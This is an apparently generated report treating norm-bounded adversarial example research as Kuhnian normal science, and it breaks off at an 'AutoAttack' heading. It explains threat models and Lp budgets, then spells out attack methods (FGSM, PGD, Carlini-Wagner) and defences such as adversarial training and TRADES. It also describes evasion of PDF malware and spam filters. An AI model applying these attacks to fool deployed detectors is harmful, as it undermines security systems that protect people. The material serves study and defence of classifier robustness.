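# Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples as Normal Science: A Case Study of a Local Paradigm in AI Safety Research

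## What is a norm-bounded adversarial example, and what did Kuhn mean by normal science?

A norm-bounded adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, that someone has altered by a strictly limited amount so that the model gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013. They slightly changed the pixel values of pictures that a good image-recognition system had labelled correctly, and the system mislabelled the new versions even though they looked the same as the originals. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), which set up a public leaderboard for defences against such attacks, put the number of papers that followed above 3,000.

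Most of these papers posed the problem in the same terms and measured success on the same scale. That makes the work a candidate for what the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called normal science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which is research that solves puzzles within a framework its community does not question. Some of the work also came to count as AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm and has no framework that all its researchers accept. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that papers on defences had mostly studied toy games unconnected to any specific security concern. Ian Goodfellow, whose earlier papers had helped start this line of research, was a co-author.

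### Classifiers, attackers and threat models

An image classifier is a function from pictures to labels. A computer stores a grey picture as a list of brightness values, one per pixel, and a colour picture as three such values per pixel, for red, green and blue. These values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the classifier as a function $F$ that takes such a list $x$ and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each possible label. These numbers add up to 1, so one can read them as probabilities, and the label with the largest number is the classifier's answer. The output of $F$ for a given picture depends on its weights, which are internal numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs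 with ten labels, such as "frog" and "truck". ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, has a thousand labels.

Researchers have used "adversarial example" in different senses. Gilmer and colleagues adopt Goodfellow's broad definition, which covers any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. This definition depends only on who supplied the input and why, so it includes a spam image composed from scratch to slip past a filter. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker starts with a picture $x$ that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a second picture $x'$, close to $x$, that gets a different label. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The change can be too small to see. Carlini and Wagner made the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 mislabel pictures by altering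 only the last binary digit of the stored values, which moves each value by one level out of 255.

A claim that a classifier is "robust" needs a threat model, which specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker without limits could tamper with the weights or paint over the picture. An attacker's goal may be specific. Someone who writes malicious software, for example, wants a detector to classify it as harmless and has little use for the opposite mistake. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and its defence, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs'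 principle from cryptography, under which a system must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design except a replaceable key.

The threat model constrains the attacker as well as the defender. If a defence's designers claim that it withstands changes up to a certain size, a researcher who fools it with a larger change has learned something worth knowing about its usefulness, but Carlini and colleagues would not count that as breaking the defence.

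Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences set the same rules for what the attacker can do. The attacker receives a picture drawn at random from the data, rather than choosing one, and may then add any change whose size, measured by a norm, stays under a fixed limit.

### Norms and the norm ball

A norm measures the length of a list of numbers. Write the change to each of the picture's $n$ values as a list $v = (v_1, \ldots, v_n)$. The Lp norm of the change is

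$$\|v\|_p = \left(|v_1|^p + \cdots + |v_n|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit we get the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The L0 norm is the number of entries that changed. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change doesn't double the count, but it is usually called one. Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels rather than changed colour values. If an attacker alters three values by 0.03, 0 and −0.04, the change has an L0 norm of 2, an L2 norm of 0.05 and an L-infinity norm of 0.04.

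Given a picture $x$ and a limit $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget, the norm ball is the set of all inputs whose distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$. The ball is round under the L2 norm, but under L-infinity it is a box, because each value can move up or down by up to $\epsilon$ independently.

A CIFAR-10 picture measures 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 1,024 pixels and 3,072 values. The usual L-infinity budget for these pictures, and the one that Croce and colleagues adopted, is 8/255. Each value may therefore move by up to 8 of the 255 levels, about 3% of the full range, so that a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. That gives 17 options per value and $17^{3072}$ pictures in the ball, a number with 3,780 digits (somewhat fewer if parts of the picture are nearly black or white already). Checking them one at a time is out of the question. If the attacker moves all 3,072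 values by the full 8 levels, the L2 length of the change is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74$$

The leaderboard's L2 budget for the same pictures is 0.5, so this change, which the L-infinity rules allow, is about three and a half times the L2 limit. An attacker with that L2 budget can use all of it on one value and move that value by 127 levels, roughly sixteen times what the L-infinity rules allow, or spread it evenly and move every value by a little over two levels. Neither ball contains the other, so resistance to one kind of attacker does not guarantee resistance to the other.

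Each ball also excludes some pictures that look the same to a person. Gilmer and colleagues point out that sliding a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a human viewer but, for most pictures, is a large change in any Lp norm. For example, a CIFAR-sized picture might have a dark wall at level 50 in its left half and a bright sky at level 200 in its right half. If the picture slides one pixel to the right and more wall fills the gap at the left, a viewer would have trouble noticing, but one column of 32 pixels switches from sky to wall, and each of its 96 values drops by 150 levels. The L-infinity change is 150/255, almost nineteen times the budget of 8/255, and the L2 change is about 5.8, more than eleven times the budget of 0.5.

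Pictures at the same L2 distance from an original can also differ greatly in how altered they look. Carlini and Wagner conceded that no distance measure captures human perception perfectly and declined to say which was best. Researchers had other reasons for using the norm ball and kept using it.

Two numbers summarise a classifier's performance. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues ideally define it, is the share that it labels correctly under every possible change within the budget. Nobody can compute this ideal figure for a network of realistic size. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no efficient general method for it is known. Researchers instead attack each picture and count those the classifier still labels correctly. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 pictures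 correctly and an attack then flips 30 of those, its clean accuracy is 90% and its measured robust accuracy is 60%. A better attack might flip some of the remaining 60, so the true robust accuracy could be lower than 60% but not higher. Counting only the correctly labelled pictures for which a mathematical proof shows that no change within the budget alters the answer gives a lower bound.

In practice, a published robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly after the strongest known attack within the budget. It can be much lower than the accuracy on clean pictures. In a 2021 snapshot of the leaderboard, the top CIFAR-10 model labelled 92.23% of clean pictures correctly and 66.56% of attacked ones, though the attacks changed no value in any picture by more than 8 levels.

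### Kuhn's account of normal science

Kuhn took his doctorate in physics at Harvard in 1949 and then moved into the history of science. He traced the central idea of his book to a year he spent among social scientists at the end of the 1950s. He was struck by how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Astronomers and chemists rarely had such disagreements, yet he doubted that they had firmer answers. He came to think the difference was that astronomers and chemists shared concrete achievements, which everyone in their field took as a model for further work.

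Before a field has such a model, it is in what Kuhn calls its pre-paradigm period. In the early eighteenth century, there were almost as many views about electricity as there were important experimenters. One group treated attraction and the generation of charge by friction as the basic facts and repulsion as a side effect. A second treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. A third thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Kuhn insists that these people were scientists, and they made discoveries. But each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and in their books they argued with rival schools as much as they investigated nature. Benjamin Franklin's theory ended most of this disagreement by explaining the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, although it never quite accounted for the repulsion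 between two negatively charged bodies. Researchers then stopped reopening first principles and began to build specialised instruments and write for one another.

Kuhn calls the work that follows such a settlement normal science, and describes it as mopping up. Scientists measure the facts that are important according to the theory, bring its predictions and their observations into closer agreement, and work out its implications where it was vague. They do not aim at novelty, and they are often intolerant of new theories that others propose. But Kuhn also thought this narrowness was essential to science, because people who have stopped arguing about foundations will investigate a small range of problems at a depth that nobody would otherwise attempt.

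Kuhn compares those problems to puzzles for two reasons. First, a puzzle has a solution, or at least everyone working on it may assume it does. Assembling pieces drawn at random from two mixed jigsaws would not test anyone's skill, because it might be impossible. A cure for cancer and a lasting peace are often not puzzles for the same reason, however much they matter. Second, rules limit what counts as a solution and how one may reach it. A child can make an attractive picture by scattering jigsaw pieces on a table, but solving the puzzle requires using all the pieces, face up and interlocked. For some sixty years after Newton's original computation, his theory appeared to predict only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, which to Kuhn would have meant setting a new puzzle rather than solving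 the old one. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the theory. During normal science, a failed attempt is blamed on the scientist rather than the theory.

Kuhn warns that a community that chooses its problems in this way can cut itself off from socially important questions, because it cannot state them as puzzles using its concepts and instruments.

On Kuhn's account, scientists learn what a good solution looks like mostly from examples, and much less from explicit rules. Wray, in *Thomas Kuhn The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, cites Johannes Kepler's model of the orbit of Mars, an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which astronomers adapted to other planets, then to moons and comets, with some ingenuity needed each time. Kuhn later called such solved problems exemplars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*,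 an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways of approaching them, and sets the standard by which scientists judge a proposed solution.

Kuhn's use of the word "paradigm" caused confusion from the start. One sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two uses of it. In his 1969 postscript, Kuhn reduced them to two: the exemplar itself, and the whole set of beliefs, values and techniques that a community shares. From here on, this report uses "paradigm" to mean exemplars and the commitments that come with them.

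An anomaly is a result that the shared framework cannot accommodate. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays because a screen in his laboratory glowed when, from what he knew of his equipment, it should have stayed dark. Most anomalies do little to threaten the framework. Astronomers knew for a long time that Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions, and nobody seriously questioned Newton's theory because of it. Kuhn found no general rule for when an anomaly becomes serious, but he described typical circumstances. The anomaly may call a fundamental principle into question, block an application that people badly need, or resist the best minds for too long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds the case of an anomaly that casts doubt on a widely used piece of equipment, so that people can no longer trust their ordinary work.

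When such doubts become widespread, the field is in crisis. Scientists propose competing versions of the paradigm, loosen the rules for solving puzzles, and question even old solutions. A crisis may end when normal methods solve the problem, when the community leaves it for a later generation with better tools, or when a new paradigm replaces the old one. Kuhn held that scientists do not give up a paradigm, even one with serious problems, until they have another to replace it.

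### Local paradigms

In the 1969 postscript, Kuhn explained that the groups he had in mind typically have about a hundred members and sometimes far fewer, and that a revolution may involve fewer than twenty-five people and pass unnoticed by everyone else. He was correcting a few readers who thought the book was about upheavals in whole sciences, because Copernicus and Einstein feature so heavily in it. A paradigm belongs to a group of practitioners before it belongs to a subject. Anyone looking for one should therefore find the group first, by seeing who attends the same specialist conferences, exchanges drafts and cites whom, and only then ask what its members share. Neighbouring groups can differ more than they realise. Kuhn tells of an investigator who asked a physicist and a chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because helium behaves like one in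 the theory of gases, and the physicist said no, because it shows no molecular spectrum.

Those two worked in mature sciences. The postscript also revises the book's account of immature sciences, granting that the rival schools of a pre-paradigm period have paradigms of their own. That leaves room for a local paradigm (not Kuhn's term), meaning a framework that one specialist community shares within a wider field that has no common framework. One example is the electricians who believed electricity was a fluid. Well before Franklin's theory united the field, they used this belief to decide which experiments were worth doing, and several of them tried to bottle the fluid, which produced the Leyden jar.

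Kuhn reserved the term "normal science" for the work of groups whose paradigm identifies challenging puzzles, offers clues to solving them and guarantees that the truly clever practitioner will succeed. A school can have a local paradigm and agree on a great deal without having a paradigm of this kind.

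## Why did researchers settle on small changes measured by a norm?

### Spam, malware and the cost of an attack

Attacks on classifiers are older than the neural-network research that popularized them. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the study of these attacks to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues examined how spammers adapt to filters. Spammers misspell words that a filter associates with spam and pad their messages with words common in ordinary mail. Domingos (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, a seminar abstract by one of Dalvi's co-authors, complained that the only remedy was to keep rebuilding the filter by hand. Dalvi's group tried to anticipate the spammers by working out their best response to a given filter and retraining the filter on the simulated attacks.

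A spammer can't change a message at will, because it still has to sell something. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, published in 2005, expressed this as a cost. Let $x^a$ be the message that the spammer would ideally send, described by a list of features such as which words it contains, and let $a_i$ be the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. Sending a different message $x$ then costs

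$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

If every feature costs the same to change, this cost is a multiple of the L1 norm of the change. So security researchers were already measuring distances, but they used them to represent an attacker's expense. A year later, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues classified attacks more generally in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, and included tampering with a system's training data.

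*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) studies an attacker who wants to get a malicious PDF file past a detector. The detector counts how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in the file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, whereas adding one is easy, so the attacker may only raise the counts, and the distance between the old file and the new one is the number of keywords added. One of the detectors tested was linear, meaning it multiplied each count by a weight, added up the results and compared the total with a threshold. The attack kept adding whichever keyword had the most influence on the total, and this detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions.

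In symbols, the attacker starts from a file $x^0$ and looks for the $x$ that minimises the detector's suspicion score $g(x)$ subject to $d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$. Replacing $g$ with an image classifier's score for the correct label, and $d$ with an Lp norm, gives roughly the problem that image researchers later adopted. Biggio and colleagues also tried the attack on images, altering a handwritten "3" until a classifier labelled it a "7". They called this a toy example and moved on to the PDF files as the more realistic case.

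Some researchers had hoped that nonlinear detectors would be safer. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDFs past a nonlinear detector. Biggio and Roli attributed this to an attack that suited linear classifiers but was too simple for nonlinear ones. The PDF study, whose co-authors included Šrndić and Laskov, used an attack that followed the gradient of the score, which is the direction in which the score changes fastest. This attack evaded nonlinear detectors as well. Neural networks were harder to evade at first, because their scores were so flat in places that the gradient gave no direction to follow. The attack succeeded against them too once it also moved the file towards known harmless ones.

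### A discovery without an attacker

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* while trying to understand what networks learn. A common assumption was that a network that recognises a picture will also recognise any picture close enough to it, since a tiny change doesn't turn a car into something else. To test this, they took a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest change $r$, measured by the L2 norm, for which $f(x + r) = l$. They could not solve this exactly, so they used a standard optimisation method that penalised both large changes and a low probability for $l$.

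As Biggio and Roli tell it, the group expected obvious changes to the background or the object's shape, but found changes that people could barely see. They made AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, label a series of pictures "ostrich" with an average change of under two levels out of 255. Random noise was far less effective. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. When the search found changes averaging about 0.06, the classifier got none right.

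The errors also carried over between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits in half and trained networks on each half. They took changes designed to fool one network and enlarged them to a size of 0.1. A network trained on the other half of the digits misclassified 43% of the resulting pictures, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. This made it hard to dismiss the errors as accidents of one training run.

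The term "adversarial example" comes from this paper, but the paper describes no attacker, and Gilmer and colleagues later noted that the work was not motivated by security.

### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the errors lay in tiny pockets, spread among the possible pictures like the rational numbers among the reals, so random sampling almost never hits one even though one is always nearby. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation that also applies to classifiers other than neural networks.

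Take a linear classifier that multiplies each value in a picture by a weight, adds everything up and answers "frog" if the total is positive. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ raises every value that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every value that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$. All of these changes push the total the same way. With $n$ weights of average size $m$, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so with weights of average size 0.1 and a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the total moves by

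$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.1 \times 3072 \approx 9.6$$

If the classifier turns totals into probabilities with the usual logistic function, that shift is enough to raise the probability of "frog" from below 1% to above 99%. If we instead move each value up or down by 8 levels at random, and every weight has a size of exactly 0.1, most of the contributions cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.17. The attacker's advantage also grows with the size of the picture. Twice as many values, with weights of the same average size, double the attacker's shift, although no single value changes by more than before.

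Neural networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that the same recipe should therefore work on a network, with the gradient taking the place of the weights:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ is the correct label, and $J$ is the cost that training tries to reduce, which is large when the network gives $y$ a low probability. The gradient shows whether raising each value in the picture would increase or decrease the cost. The attacker then moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the cost. This attack, called the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient per picture, while the 2013 method needed a search. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, it made one network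 misclassify 89.4% of the pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Later attacks mostly repeat the same step many times.

The linear account also fits the way errors carry over from one model to another, since models trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got a picture wrong, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The deep network and a much less linear type of model agreed on 54.3% of their shared errors. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that errors persisted over a wide range of $\epsilon$ along a single direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. They conceded that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

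### Inherited labels

Testing a classifier on a new picture requires a correct label, which a person usually has to supply. If a norm ball is small enough that every picture in it shows the same thing, they all inherit the label of the picture at its centre. A program can then search the ball and count any change in the classifier's answer as an error, without a person checking the pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to a learner that asks for labels on new points and gets them from a rule that copies a nearby point's label. Gilmer and colleagues call the method label propagation, and add that automatic evaluation is difficult anywhere else in the space of possible inputs.

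According to Gilmer and colleagues, researchers chose Lp-bounded adversarial examples because they were easy to evaluate. They wrote in 2018 that Goodfellow and his co-authors had intended these examples as a toy problem in their 2014 paper, and had hoped that its solution would generalise to other problems. This is a recollection from four years later, but Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 paper, and the 2014 paper is consistent with that account. The 2014 paper is largely about what the errors reveal about networks, which it compares to a Potemkin village, convincing on ordinary data but exposed as a fake elsewhere.

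The 2014 paper also describes other ways to make a network fail, which never became standard. One was to treat the picture as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value and rotate that point slightly towards the gradient. This reliably produced errors, but training on the rotated pictures helped less, perhaps because they were easier to resist. Another was to feed the network pure noise. A CIFAR-10 network assigned a probability above 50% to one of its ten labels for 93.4% of noise pictures, and in about half of these cases the label was "frog". A noise picture has no original from which to take a correct label. In an appendix on the subject, Goodfellow and colleagues report that they could train an MNIST network to reject such noise completely, but this did not noticeably improve its accuracy on real digits, whereas training on norm-bounded examples did.

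Researchers working with images also no longer had to preserve a payload. A malicious PDF still has to do its damage after the attacker alters it, and a spam message still has to deliver its advertisement, but a randomly chosen photograph of a frog has no such function.

### How the budgets became fixed

A changed image can be assumed to keep the original's label only if the change is small enough. To set a limit, Goodfellow and colleagues began with the precision of digital images. A camera that stores 256 levels discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to one. This argument favors the L-infinity norm, which limits the change to each value separately, but it justifies only a very small budget. For MNIST they used a budget of 0.25 and defended it differently in a footnote, arguing that each pixel in a digit is roughly either ink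 or no ink and that people can still read the digits after changes of that size.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the limits on the change to each pixel that became standard, 0.3 for MNIST and 8 levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10. They gave no reason for either in the main text. They called the L-infinity ball a natural notion, citing the 2014 paper, and left better measures of how similar two pictures look to future research. The MNIST limit is much larger, at about 76 levels out of 255. Digits can still be recovered after changes of that size because rounding each pixel of a purely black-and-white picture to 0 or 1 undoes any change smaller than 0.5.

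The budget cannot be set too high, however. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, which would fool any classifier. Uri Shaham and colleagues had nevertheless reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, but they had tested their defence only against the one-step attack.

Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited other researchers to attack their two networks. Anyone who wanted to compare a new attack or defence with theirs had a good reason to use the same limits on perturbation size, whether or not those limits were well chosen. RobustBench later used the same limit for CIFAR-10.

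A single agreed budget makes results easy to compare, but it gives less information than the method security researchers had used. In the PDF study, Biggio and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 50 added keywords and plotted how many malicious files got through at each limit. Biggio and Roli recommend such curves because the classifier that does best without an attack may do worse than another as attacks get stronger. Mądry and colleagues also plotted accuracy at several budgets, but their headline results were for one budget per dataset.

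### From toy problem to security threat

Some researchers continued to study small perturbations as a question about how networks generalise, but many others presented them as a danger. Mądry and colleagues opened their paper with self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection, and suggested that "secure neural networks are within reach". Gilmer and colleagues found stronger language in other papers. Xingjun Ma and colleagues called such perturbations a "major security concern in real-world applications", and Cihang Xie and colleagues wrote of "a great security danger" to commercial systems. In many papers, part of the threat was that people might not notice the change.

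Biggio and Roli think this confuses two purposes. To find out how sensitive a network is, you should look for the smallest change that causes an error, but someone attacking a real system has no reason to stop there. The PDF study had already pointed out that a file that barely slips under the detector's threshold will be caught as soon as somebody adjusts it, so a sensible attacker uses all the freedom available to make the detector confidently wrong. Norm-bounded attacks did come to work this way, pushing the error as far as the budget allowed, but the budget still came from the study of sensitivity.

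Biggio and Roli also complain that newcomers dated the subject to 2014 and rediscovered results that security researchers already had, such as attacking a substitute model when the real one is out of reach. They have a stake in this, since much of the older work is their own. But Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google, agree that the literature on perturbation defences developed largely without close connections to the older security work. In the PDF study, the limit on added keywords described what an attacker could do to a file. The limit of 8 levels was first used to ensure that a changed image of a frog still showed a frog, but papers on defences came to use it to describe an attacker as well.

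## Which attacks, training methods and proofs did the field share?

### The min-max problem

Ordinary training searches for weights $\theta$ that make a network's average cost small. Mądry and colleagues call this cost the loss and write it $L(\theta, x, y)$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter each picture first, and trained the network to keep the loss small even then:

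$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem of finding, with the weights fixed, the change $\delta$ within the norm ball that raises the loss most. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst loss over all pictures, and the minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights that make the average as small as possible. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.1 on a picture and 5 on the worst picture in the ball around it, while another has losses of 0.4 and 0.9. The first network is better by the ordinary standard, but the second is better by the min-max standard because its worst loss is lower.

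Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on them from 1939. Mądry and colleagues noticed that most earlier attacks and defences were partial solutions to this particular problem. The fast gradient sign method approximates the inner maximum in one step, and training on its output is a rough attempt at the whole problem. The formula also defines success without reference to any particular attack. If the loss is small enough at the worst point of every ball, no permitted change fools the network. But researchers could not compute the maximum exactly and had to search for it, and a search that falls short of the maximum makes a network look more robust than it is.

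### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues searched with projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attacker climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.) The attacker starts from a random point in the ball, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pushes any value that has left the ball back to its edge, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

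Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ projects back into the ball. For CIFAR-10, with its budget of 8 levels out of 255, they used steps of 2 levels, with 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest test.

A value that is 100 in the original picture may range from 92 to 108. Say the random start puts it at 105. The first step raises it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. By now the other 3,071 values have moved too, and the gradient at the new picture may point the other way for this value, in which case the third step lowers it to 106. The fast gradient sign method cannot make such corrections, because it uses only the gradient at the original picture. Under the L2 norm, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and shrinks the whole change to fit the budget if it gets too long.

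Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had already repeated the signed step in 2016. Mądry and colleagues added evidence that the search was good enough to build a defence on. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many points, far apart in the ball, but with almost the same loss and no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients won't do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to withstand PGD would therefore withstand all such attackers. They conceded that there could be isolated points with a much higher loss that a gradient-based search would not find.

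### Adversarial training and its cost

In adversarial training, the program runs PGD on each batch of pictures against the current weights, then updates the weights using the attacked pictures and their original labels. It has to generate new attacked pictures each time because the weights have changed since the last update.

Training on attacked pictures does not obviously solve the min-max problem, because the weights and the worst change depend on each other. Mądry and colleagues cited Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for smooth functions, one can find the inner maximum, hold it fixed, and follow the gradient there to reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply to their method, because their networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. As evidence that the method works anyway, they reported that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during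 training.

They also found that the training works only if the attack used in it is strong and the network is large. At large budgets, networks trained against the one-step attack learned to handle the narrow set of pictures it produces, but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks that could learn to classify ordinary pictures gave every picture the same label when trained against PGD. After PGD training, the larger CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. It got 56.1% right under the one-step attack and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

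Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Training with seven attack steps per weight update therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) puts the usual slowdown at more than tenfold.

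Reducing the computation needed for the inner step became a research problem of its own. Ali Shafahi and colleagues used one backward pass to compute gradients for both the picture and the weights, updated both at once, and reused each batch several times. Eric Wong and colleagues returned to a single signed step but took it from a random starting point. Both methods lost little robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested many published networks. Shafahi's classified 41.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and Wong's 43.2%, compared with 44.0% for Mądry's.

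### Weighing clean against robust accuracy

Mądry's objective counts only the loss on attacked pictures, so it has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues began by splitting the errors under attack into two kinds. A classifier gets an attacked picture wrong either because it was already wrong about the original, or because it was right but the original lies within $\epsilon$ of the boundary where its answer changes. If it mislabels 13 of 100 clean pictures and an attacker can flip another 40, its robust error is 53%. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each kind:

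$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the attacked picture $x'$ and on the original, whether or not the original answer was right. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. With a weight of 0.1, a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network reached 91.3% accuracy on clean pictures and 26.5% under PGD. The figures were 87.0% and 44.7% with a weight of 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% with a weight of 5.

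Zhang and colleagues use a toy example to show why accuracy on clean inputs can trade off against robustness. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes is always right on clean inputs, but an attacker can always fool it by moving the input into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attacker can make it worse. The example is a little unfair, since moving an input into the next stripe changes its correct label, which a small budget is supposed to rule out.

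*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, presents a case without this flaw. Suppose a very large number of features are each slightly correlated with the correct label. A classifier that averages them can be very accurate, but an attacker can reverse the average by shifting every feature slightly. A robust classifier has to ignore these features, so it is less accurate on clean data.

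Real photographs may not resemble that case, but robust models do lose clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. On CIFAR-10, with the usual L-infinity budget, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on average. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred labels, it was 17.5 points lower.

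TRADES also opened a new line of work, because its second term does not use the correct label and so works on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with extra unlabelled data.

Other researchers rewrote the min-max problem itself. Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) collects several versions. In one, a network must withstand most of the changes in the ball instead of every one. In another, the attacker and the defender have different objectives, whereas in Mądry's formula the attacker maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes.

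### The smallest change that works

A PGD attacker has a fixed budget and does as much damage as possible. Carlini and Wagner had posed the problem the other way round in 2016, as a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. They looked for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

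Here $Z$ stands for the logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities in its last step. If "frog" has a score of 9 and the target label "truck" has a score of 4, then $f$ is 5, and it falls to 0 when the two scores are equal. $\kappa$ sets how far "truck" must lead before the attacker stops trying to widen the gap, and at $\kappa = 0$ any lead is enough.

The constant $c$ balances the two aims. If it is too small, the search stays at the original picture. If it is too large, the search reaches the wrong label but changes the picture more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to find a good value for each picture. When they compared versions of the attack, they tried 20 values of $c$ and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each, a total of 200,000 steps per picture.

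They also compared seven choices of $f$. The worst was cross-entropy, which earlier researchers had used most often, and the best found changes about a third as large. Their explanation was that some losses are almost flat around the original picture and steep near the adversarial example, in one case by a factor of about half a million, so no single value of $c$ suits both places.

To keep each pixel value between 0 and 1, they wrote it as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and searched over $w$, which can be any real number. Their attacks for the other two norms were more complicated. For L0, for instance, they ran the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that mattered least, until too few unfrozen pixels remained for the attack to succeed.

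Other researchers soon adopted the loss without the rest of the attack. Mądry and colleagues used it inside PGD with a fixed budget and labelled the result "CW". When a later paper reports a "C&W" attack with a number of steps and an L-infinity budget, it usually means this hybrid rather than the original search.

### AutoAttack

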